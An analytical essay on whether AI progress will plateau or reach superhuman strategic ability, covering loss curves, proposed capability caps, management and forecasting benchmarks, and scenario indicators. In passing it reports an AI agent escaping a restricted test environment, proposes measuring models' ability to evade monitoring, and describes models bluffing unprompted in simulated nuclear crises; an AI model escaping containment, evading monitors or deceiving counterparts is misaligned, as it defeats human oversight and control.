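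The bigger problem with the calculation is that halving the error on text is a strange goal. Nobody buys a model for its ability to predict text, and small reductions in error can bring large gains in ability. Imagine a task with 100 steps, all of which have to go right. A model that fails 2% of the time at each step will finish the task 13% of the time. With a 1% failure rate it finishes 37% of the time, and with 0.5%, 61%. Each halving of the failure rate roughly doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time. (Failing at a step is not the same as mispredicting a word, so this shows only how errors compound.)

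OpenAI's own figures fit this pattern. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal measurements of perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and labs usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. On a set of OpenAI's computer code, KIberblick reports, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is only about a sixth, but GPT-4 could only just do useful step-by-step reasoning, while the recent model, in Pachocki's account, solved long-open mathematics problems "one after another". By the 2020 rule, ignoring the unknown floor, that fall would take about 37 times more computing power, or four years of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

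Reinforcement learning can also raise ability while barely changing the loss. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point about three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses are nearly identical, at 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, Faisal reports. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, about 0.876, but scored only 137, below o1 and o3.

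### A plateau that ended

Pretraining at OpenAI stalled for a while. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes from the company's figures that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining improved again by a large margin starting with GPT-5.3.

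People noticed the stall in pretraining at the time. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that labs had made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4 and had turned to reinforcement learning, which he considers extremely inefficient. It may be inefficient because a model can work for hours and learn only whether it succeeded, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every word. Ord's argument was reasonable, and he was right about the stall, but progress in AI as a whole sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came at roughly the time when reasoning models arrived and while, according to the OpenAI figures, the company's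 pretraining was flat.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is partly an artefact of measuring loss on code. OpenAI trains its recent models more heavily on code, so they might look better at prediction in general than they are. OpenAI also admits that the sample is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov computed the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the choice of data made little difference to his results. This weakens Ord's objection somewhat, but only for open-weight models.

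In 2026 there is little sign of a general stall. KIberblick cites an estimate by METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate now doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the seven months the OECD paper used for software. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that AI has proved the conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones, and that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Genewein and colleagues also list a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

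These results are strong evidence that AI as a whole has not stalled yet, but weaker evidence about whether it will stall by 2030. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, but that the current way of building AI could also reach its natural limits by then. Almost all of the results are in mathematics or software, where someone can check the work quickly, so a reader could accept them all and still reasonably expect strategic ability to stall.

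### Would AI stop at the human level?

Genewein and colleagues offer several reasons to think AI is unlikely to catch up with humans and then stay at that level, which is how people often imagine a plateau. They treat the human level as one position on a long scale of machine intelligence and discuss four ways to go beyond it: training larger systems, finding new kinds of AI, combining many AI agents into a collective, and using AI to improve AI. A lasting stop at the human level would require all four to fail at about the same point. Shortages of chips or credit could make them fail, but there is no obvious reason for that to happen just as AI matches people.

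One possible reason for a plateau is that AI learns from human writing. A system trained to predict what people write might level off near the best of what people have written. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit where a computer can score the results, because the model can discover methods that nobody has written down. It helps much less with strategic decisions. A plateau near the human level is therefore more plausible for strategic ability than for mathematics, and that is the plateau that matters most to strategic management.

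Even if the best models stopped improving, using them would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", in which what the best AI can now do only at great expense becomes a cheap commodity. They concede that the most competitive uses, such as defending against cyberattacks, might still require the largest and most expensive models. Someone planning for a plateau should therefore still expect the world to change after 2026. A consulting firm in 2032 might have no better AI than today's, but its clients and competitors would all have the same AI for almost nothing.

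### A plateau by agreement

The most detailed account of a chosen plateau is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* describes a "Plan A" in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a deliberate reference to nuclear deterrence. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have come without the deal, according to the scenario's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

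The scenario is mainly a recommendation. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it does predict what would happen if they did. It wrote the plan as a story to see where the plan would break down, as it thinks most AI policy proposals would if anyone tried to describe them succeeding in detail. One reader objected that the scenario depends on politicians accepting the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the US government might then take over the AI companies. This is a good objection, because a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would have an obvious reason not to leave it in private hands.

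*AI 2040* also doesn't describe much of a plateau. Companies keep making AI more capable, slowly and together, and a footnote puts the growth in the average person's real wealth during the 2030s at about 200-fold. A business school that heard "superintelligence delayed until 2040" and planned for 14 years of little change would be badly wrong.

AI companies have begun to discuss limiting capability themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out two principles. Labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve. Labs should also have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity. They follow Pachocki, who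 argues that models soon outgrow most tests, while falling perplexity has signalled new abilities for years. Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal sets no figure for the first limit, names no one to check compliance and includes no penalty for breaking the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now. A movable limit can still restrain a company if the conditions for moving it are demanding, but at present each company would decide for itself whether it had met them.

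In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Labs could also cheat on a cap. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. A cap would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade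 monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the capability score at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the same pattern holds for the leading labs' closed models. If it does, a cap would at most halve the rate of progress. The effect could be smaller, because labs under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover. Halving the rate would not produce a plateau, though it might be well worth doing for safety.

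So far, companies have delayed AI development for weeks rather than years. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. A plateau lasting years would need an agreement that competitors and governments kept even when they could gain by breaking it.

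A pause by agreement could also end very quickly, because a government can leave an agreement overnight, whereas a shortage of electricity or chips would ease gradually. Unless the agreement also covered chip production, factories would keep making chips during the pause. If companies' purchases of computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, then after four years they would be buying 39 times as much each quarter as when the pause began, and their researchers would have four years' worth of ideas to try on it.

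## Superhuman strategic ability: what it means and how it is tested

The claim that AI has overtaken people at strategy needs a testable definition. A LessWrong essay proposed the standard of beating the best human groups, and the hardest part of that standard is carrying out a strategy. An AI that wrote a better merger plan than any investment bank would not qualify if it couldn't also negotiate the deal, keep the staff and change course when a regulator objected.

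### Skill and the means to use it

An AI is strategically superhuman, as the essay defines it, only if it has enough resources to compete with the strongest human actors. An AI sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power, however clever it is. One reader objected that a small agent on a laptop, with little money, no enforced limits and goals that conflicted with human interests, would achieve very little, so its existence would hardly mean that humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent doesn't meet the definition. The reader still doubted that even the best human groups are very powerful without a lot of money, but agreed that an AI with better strategy than people and, say, $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

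The reply preserves the definition, but it oddly implies that a company could make a system strategically superhuman overnight by giving it a budget and the authority to sign contracts, without changing the system. Counting such means makes sense for someone worried about human extinction, since an AI with no means of acting is not much of a threat. For a business school, it is more useful to separate skill from means, because researchers can test skill, and a board supplies the means when it decides how much to delegate.

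According to the essay, people who use AI might in principle stay ahead of AI systems, but those systems could probably adopt most of the same aids. The two management studies that most directly tested AI's strategic skill compared it with people who weren't supposed to use AI, an easier standard than the definition sets.

### What makes a decision strategic

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) draws five features of strategic decisions from management research: high stakes, lasting commitments, slow and noisy feedback, a lack of precedent, and complexity. Strategic decisions are complex because their parts depend on one another.

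A carmaker deciding whether to build a battery factory faces all five difficulties. The factory will be profitable only if the company also redesigns its cars and retrains its dealers. It costs billions, and the company couldn't sell it for that much if the plan failed. Sales figures take years to arrive, and by then a recession or a new subsidy will have made them hard to interpret. No earlier change in the industry is similar enough to copy.

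Computers surpassed human experts at chess, Go and StarCraft II years ago, but those systems trained on huge numbers of games with a clear winner, and a company cannot practise a merger that way. Large language models made superhuman strategic ability a more practical question, because they can read a messy briefing about a situation they have never seen and propose a decision.

### Eight years at a battery company

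Allen and McDonald tested language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that many business schools use to teach students about investing in a new technology while an old one still earns most of the money. The player runs a fictional company for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology, supercapacitors, the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget.

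Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery almost regardless of what the player does. Research on supercapacitors earns nothing for several years, but sales can then grow very quickly if the player has kept funding the right features. A player who spends too much on that research too early leaves the company without the profits it needs to continue. Players also lose their jobs if they badly miss their sales forecasts or lose money three years in a row.

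Allen and McDonald ran 21 proprietary and 13 open models through the simulation. Their software gave each model the information a student would see and asked it for 14 numbers a year. They also rewrote the briefing and renamed the company, its products and its customers, so that models could not simply recall published advice. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. None of the six could give useful advice about "EnergyCo", the disguised version.

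The simulation doesn't tell players whether to maximise profit or growth, so Allen and McDonald combined three results: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the last year (which they left out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice). They rescaled each result *x* to (*x* − lowest)/(highest − lowest), so the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1, and then averaged the three. Composite scores can therefore be compared only within one set of runs. They also depend on the equal weights, and ranking the models by profit alone would give a quite different order.

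The baseline was the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university, made between 2018 and 2025. Early models, such as GPT-3.5, did much worse than the average student. By early 2025 several models did better than that average, led by OpenAI's o3-mini. But then GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 fell below it, as did later models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.

The weaker frontier models put too much into the old business. They made good profits but earned little from supercapacitors, and they often got fired early. GPT-5, for example, cited long lead times to justify pausing all research on the new technology, although long lead times are the reason to start early.

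Allen and McDonald checked two other explanations. In a version of the simulation where nobody could be fired, the pattern was similar, so the firing rules were not the main cause. They also told the models to focus on the emerging technology, in case GPT-5 and the others had assumed that profit was the goal. Those models improved slightly but still did worse than the best lighter models had done with the open-ended instructions. The previous winner, o3-mini, did much worse with the new instruction, overspending on the technology and getting fired. Such a large change in response to one sentence is a reason to doubt its judgement.

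This is only partly a decline over time. According to their version numbers, o3 and o4-mini date from the same day in April 2025, yet o4-mini came second overall and o3 was among the disappointments. Some of the difference may therefore be between lighter and heavier models rather than earlier and later ones. The poor results from late 2025 do support a trend, but the study's newest models date from December 2025, and the project's public leaderboard, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same "recent regression" without naming any newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may or may not have the same bias.

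The students aren't an ideal comparison either. They had taken a course on disruptive technologies, which probably primed them to expect the twist, and they worked alone for an hour or two. Beating them is an achievement for a general-purpose program, but beating the best boards would be much harder.

### Choosing between ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on real outcomes that nobody knew yet, whereas a simulation has a right answer that its designers built in. The test used 30 American technology projects that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, about 20 models predicted which projects would raise the most, and the researchers registered the predictions publicly before the results came in.

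Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The models worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words that left out how much each project had raised so far. Each of 346 managers made three of the same comparisons. Three MBA-trained investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any software.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation with actual funds raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five funds captured |
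|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best investor got 67% of pairs right according to the paper's results section, but roughly 60% according to its introduction and discussion. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, a University of Michigan news article (Smelser, 2026), repeats the lower figure as three in five. The higher figure is more plausible, because a rank correlation of 0.45 would normally go with about 65% of pairs. On that figure, the best human was right about two times in three, compared with about four times in five for the best model.

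The gap is still large, but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). The comparison also favours the models, because it sets the best of some 20 models against the best of only three investors. The difference is much clearer against the managers' combined ranking (p = 0.001), and most of the GPT-5 models scored nearly as well as Gemini, so one model's chance high score does not explain the result.

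The last column shows the money raised by each evaluator's top five picks as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers ranked the field badly, but their top five did about as well as the good models' picks and far better than the best investor's. One project raised $481,926, roughly two-fifths of the total for the actual top five, so this measure mostly depends on spotting one or two big successes. Spotting them may be the skill that matters in venture investing, and on this evidence AI has no clear advantage over a crowd of managers.

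A second round tested only models, on 26 projects, and gave slightly lower correlations, partly because many of the projects raised almost nothing. "We are not saying that the 'chess moment' has arrived," Csaszar told Smelser, and he pointed out that strategy has no recognised champion for AI to beat, as chess had in Garry Kasparov.

### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, the forecasting platform, has compared AI with people for longer and on a much wider range of events. In summer 2026 it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down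 from nine the season before.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. In the summer of 2025, a bot that Metaculus built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, 2026, a bot was leading that summer's Cup by 40 points and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported. De Neufville has a stake in the subject because he works with a company that makes forecasting agents, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a separate set of questions.

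A raw hit rate would be a poor measure of forecasting skill because questions vary so much in difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise. Head-to-head comparisons avoid this problem, which makes the Metaculus results some of the best evidence that AI can match skilled people at forecasting.

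Forecasting is only part of strategy, though. A typical Metaculus question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Tesla's board needs to know how many the company would deliver if it cut prices, or closed a factory instead. The board's job is also to change that number, which the forecaster has no influence over.

### Opponents that react

Real rivals respond to what a strategist does. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model announced its intended action and then privately chose its real one, so Payne could see when it was bluffing. The models bluffed without being told to and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

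The models' success depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75% when there was a deadline. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. Payne's models played only each other, so the win rates don't measure how they would do against experienced diplomats. Refusing to back down can beat an opponent that also refuses and still be terrible advice in a nuclear crisis.

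*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler kind of conflict but had a better standard to measure play against. Its software invents new two-player card games with betting, so a model can't have memorised the solution. Twelve models, some from September 2026, played over 40,000 matches in 50 such games. For 27 games the researchers could calculate the equilibrium, meaning play that no opponent can exploit. Frontier models did as well against it as a perfect player would, while weaker models lost. The games involve bluffing and hidden information, but each deal is short and the rules list every possible move.

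Results from longer games are less impressive. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the computer game Civilization V, where eight players compete over hundreds of turns in war, science, culture and diplomacy. The models set the overall strategy, and the game's own software moved the units. Over 307 games, none of the models consistently beat the game's built-in strategist, an ordinary set of rules with no language model. The best model's rating was 1503, compared with 1500 for the built-in program. The models changed strategy only about two to six times a game, mostly when they were already losing, while the built-in program did so almost 20 times. All seven models were older than the best ones in *GENSTRAT*, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

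### Ordinary research work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks from jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to human colleagues. They suspected that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and AI companies sometimes train models to do well on them. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

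Newer models led to the same conclusion. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models tested by November met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

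None of this was strategy, and a think tank's articles have much lower stakes than a merger. But planning a research project is a small version of the same problem, since someone has to decide what is worth doing before there is any data. If a model can't yet make such decisions as well as a good employee, it would be surprising if it could make them better than the best executive teams. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The same newsletter included the finding that AI could not yet do Epoch AI's work.

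### Can AI theorise about a new future?

Some strategy scholars doubt that better test scores would settle whether AI has superhuman strategic ability. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate in the journal Strategy Science, sets out the positions. Teppo Felin and Felipe Csaszar disagree most sharply.

Felin thinks AI cannot do strategy because a model learns patterns from past text, whereas a strategist forms a theory about the future and often has to disagree with nearly everyone. He imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633. Its answer to a question about Galileo would be that the Earth does not go round the Sun, because that was the view in almost all its training text. He also cites Bonelli's study of venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. They got better at picking companies that resembled past successes, but backed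 fewer of the unusual ones that become rare, huge successes.

Csaszar replies that people also learn only from the past. He imagines companies using a large system of AI agents, rather than a chief executive asking a chatbot for the next move. Some agents would propose plans while others criticised them or played the part of competitors and customers, and the system would evaluate millions of combinations of business models and markets. Chess programs beat people in a similar way, by combining a fairly rough judgement of each position with an enormous search. He thinks AI will get better at strategy once scholars make strategy verifiable enough for a machine to learn from the results.

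The forecasting results contradict Felin's broadest claim, that a language model "can say nothing useful about the future" beyond summarising how people already talk about it. Bots that tie with professional forecasters on events after their training data ended are making useful predictions, and so was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it ranked ventures that hadn't existed when it was trained. Felin could still argue more narrowly that predicting which gadget will attract backers needs no new theory of how the world works. Csaszar and colleagues concede that this may be true of their Kickstarter task.

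The Back Bay Battery result is good evidence of a bias in particular models, but not of a limit on the whole technology. GPT-5 and its contemporaries stuck with the old business, which fits Felin's argument that AI looks backward "by construction", and Allen and McDonald mention his argument. But if Felin were right, o3-mini should have had the same problem, and it balanced the two technologies better than the average student.

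The thought experiment about Galileo is also weaker than it looks. Most human scholars in 1633 would have given the wrong answer too. A fairer test would give the model Galileo's observations and ask what explains them. Felin refers to a real version of the experiment, a set of models called Ranke-4B that a University of Zurich team trained only on texts from before dates such as 1913. He says they reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time. But judging by their name, they probably have about 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their failure is weak evidence about the best models. AI's recent mathematical proofs are also evidence against the view that it can only restate what it has read. But proofs are much easier to verify than corporate strategies, so they support Csaszar's condition as much as his optimism.

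Csaszar's case for search is also less secure than the chess comparison suggests, because it depends on the AI's ratings staying equally accurate as it considers more strategies. Suppose the value of possible strategies follows a bell curve, and an AI picks the one it rates highest. If its ratings correlate 0.74 with the truth, as Gemini's rankings did, the best-rated of 30 strategies will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best-rated of a million will be about 3.6 better.

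An AI's ratings may be less accurate across a million strategies, because most of them would be strange ones that no company has tried, and Felin thinks AI cannot judge those. If the correlation between ratings and actual results fell to 0.2 for such strategies, the top-rated one of a million would be only about 1 standard deviation better than a typical one, which is worse than choosing carefully among 30 familiar options. A chess program can correct its rough judgements by looking ahead to positions where one side has clearly won, but a company has no similar check short of trying the strategy. No test so far has had an AI search through a huge number of business strategies and then checked whether the top-rated one worked.

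Jessica Hullman, another contributor to the debate, notes that training a model to judge big, innovative decisions would require examples with known right answers, and it isn't clear what those would look like. This is a problem for Csaszar's plan to make strategy verifiable. Karim Lakhani, also a contributor, thinks critics compare AI with an ideal reasoner instead of with real executives, who mostly rely on rules of thumb. In one of his laboratory's studies, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities. Lakhani's point is fair when the question is whether AI is useful, but AI would have to do more than beat the average professional to be superhuman.

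Mari Sako thinks strategy starts with deciding what the problem is, an objection that fits the evidence better than Felin's. In every test of strategy so far, the researchers chose the problem. For example, they told models to run a battery company with two technologies, or to rank 30 projects. No test required a model to consider whether the battery company should sell itself, or whether any of the 30 projects was worth funding.

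### How far success in tests carries over

The tests cover different parts of strategy, and none combines the features that make real strategy hard.

| Test | Decisions that bind later ones | Rivals that react | Outcome in the real world | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back Bay Battery | Yes | No | No | 249 MBA students |
| Kickstarter ventures | No | No | Yes, within weeks | 346 managers, 3 investors |
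| Metaculus teams | No | No | Yes, within months | 10 professional forecasters |
| Nuclear crises | Yes | Yes | No | Other models |
| Generated betting games | Within one deal | Yes | No | Other models, perfect play |
| Civilization V | Yes | Yes | No | A rule-based program |

Tests that use real outcomes measure only the AI's predictions, and tests in which it faces opponents or the consequences of its earlier decisions take place in artificial worlds. No test compares AI with a group that could be called the world's best at strategy. The Metaculus professionals come closest to being the best in their field, which is forecasting rather than strategy.

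Success in several partial tests could still be good evidence if they all measured one underlying skill. *GENSTRAT* offers some support for this, since a model's ranking in the betting games predicted its performance in other new games, including a negotiation, better than a ranking of general ability did. But in the management studies, models that did well on one test often did poorly on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the best at picking Kickstarter ventures but did worse than the average student at running the company in Back Bay Battery. Claude models were near the bottom on Kickstarter, yet Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best at Back Bay Battery. Spotting a good opportunity and managing one for eight years seem to be separate skills, at least in models from 2025.

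On the evidence available in late 2026, AI matches skilled people at forecasting many kinds of events. In one study, it ranked new ventures from short descriptions better than managers and investors did. It also plays small, well-defined games of conflict extremely well. There is no comparable evidence that it can outperform the best executives at committing a company's money over several years against capable rivals.

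A direct test would be slow. Even if an AI made the right call on 60% of big decisions and the best boards on only 50%, which would be an enormous advantage in business, researchers would need about 390 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need an agreed way to judge which decisions were right. A large company might make only a few decisions that big in a decade, so the AI would be long out of date before researchers had collected enough of them.

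## Telling which future is arriving

A direct test of whether AI beats the best boards at strategy would take many years, so a business school hiring professors for the next decade needs earlier signs. Planners get these by choosing indicators, setting triggers and deciding how often to check the indicators.

### Choosing what to watch

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people often cite when they argue about the pace of AI.

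| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more ability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts of AGI moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are a biased sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New training methods could break them |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record |
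| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nobody agrees how quickly use will spread |

The ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, but not how well it predicts a date or whether it can separate two particular futures. Investment could keep growing for years even if AI never makes better strategic decisions than a good board, because customers would still pay for AI that is superb at programming and analysis. So some of the most robust signals in the table are of little use for judging whether AI will surpass people at strategy, the question that matters most in strategic management.

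Sarma and colleagues also list abilities and effects to monitor: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, returns on investment in computing, and capabilities that matter for national security. Strategic ability isn't among them. The closest measure is AI's contribution to new research directions, which they list under research automation. Choosing what to research resembles a strategic decision because feedback is slow and there is often no precedent.

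General capability and strategic ability, the two questions that separate the four strategic management scenarios, need different indicators. The length of software tasks AI can complete is a reasonable indicator of general capability. For strategic ability, a field could track how often experts adopt AI's research proposals without knowing who wrote them, or whether investment committees that follow AI's picks do better than those that overrule them.

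Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI automating more than half of AI research, and AI autonomously completing software projects that last several weeks. But they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance once AI crosses them.

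That history can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps policy stayed the same because nobody had committed to doing anything. A sensible compromise is a trigger that requires named people to meet and reconsider the plan but leaves the conclusion open.

How often to check an indicator depends on how fast it changes. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, they will grow tenfold between annual checks but not quite double between quarterly ones. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to be annual but needed two interim updates in 2025. Annual checks are probably enough for things that change slowly, such as how many boards let AI make decisions.

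### How much one observation should change a forecast

Suppose a planner gives a superhuman future and a plateau even odds. An indicator would appear in 80% of superhuman futures and 20% of plateaus. If *S* is the superhuman future and *E* is the appearance of the indicator, Bayes' rule gives

P(*S* | *E*) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The planner starts at 1 to 1. If the indicator appears, the planner multiplies by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. If it hasn't appeared by the agreed date, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 and the probability falls to 0.2.

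An indicator with an 80% chance of appearing in each future has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it leaves the probability at 0.5. For example, if AI proves another famous theorem in 2028, that will be weak evidence about which future has arrived, because the systems of 2026 could already prove famous theorems and would still be available during a plateau.

Planners who treat correlated indicators as independent will be too confident, because they count the same evidence twice. A second, independent indicator with the same ratio of 4 would raise the odds of a superhuman future to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But two indicators that both rely on software tests will usually rise together. Suppose that once the first has appeared, the second follows in 95% of superhuman futures and 90% of plateaus. The second indicator's ratio is then only 1.06, and the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.81.

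Using only two futures can also exaggerate what an indicator shows. Suppose the four strategic management scenarios have the invented probabilities given earlier. Suppose also that software task lengths keep growing, and that this happens in 80% of futures where general capability rises and 20% of those where it levels off.

| Scenario | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman strategist | 28% | 36% |
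| Brilliant staff | 42% | 54% |
| Plateau | 27% | 9% |
| Frozen strategist | 3% | 1% |

The evidence against a plateau is strong, but it raises the probability of Superhuman strategist by only eight percentage points. It raises the probability of Brilliant staff by more, and Brilliant staff remains one and a half times as likely as Superhuman strategist because rising task lengths are equally common in both. Someone considering only the two headline futures would have taken the same evidence as a reason to expect superhuman strategists.

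Nobody knows the true likelihoods, and people who disagree about them will reach different conclusions. It still helps to write down estimates before the data arrive, because otherwise people can decide afterwards that whatever happened is what they expected under their preferred future.

### The multi-week trigger in late 2026

METR bases its time horizons on more than a hundred software tasks, timing human experts on most of them and estimating the times for the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's results, relating the chance of success to the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works.

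At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. AI hasn't met the multi-week trigger on this measure. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach three working weeks around May 2027.

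Whether AI has met the trigger also depends on which projects count and how often AI has to succeed at them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it expected AI to handle only tasks that would take a person hours or days. Two planners who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether AI had passed the trigger long ago or was nowhere near it. A usable version of the trigger has to state the kind of project, the required success rate and who judges the result.

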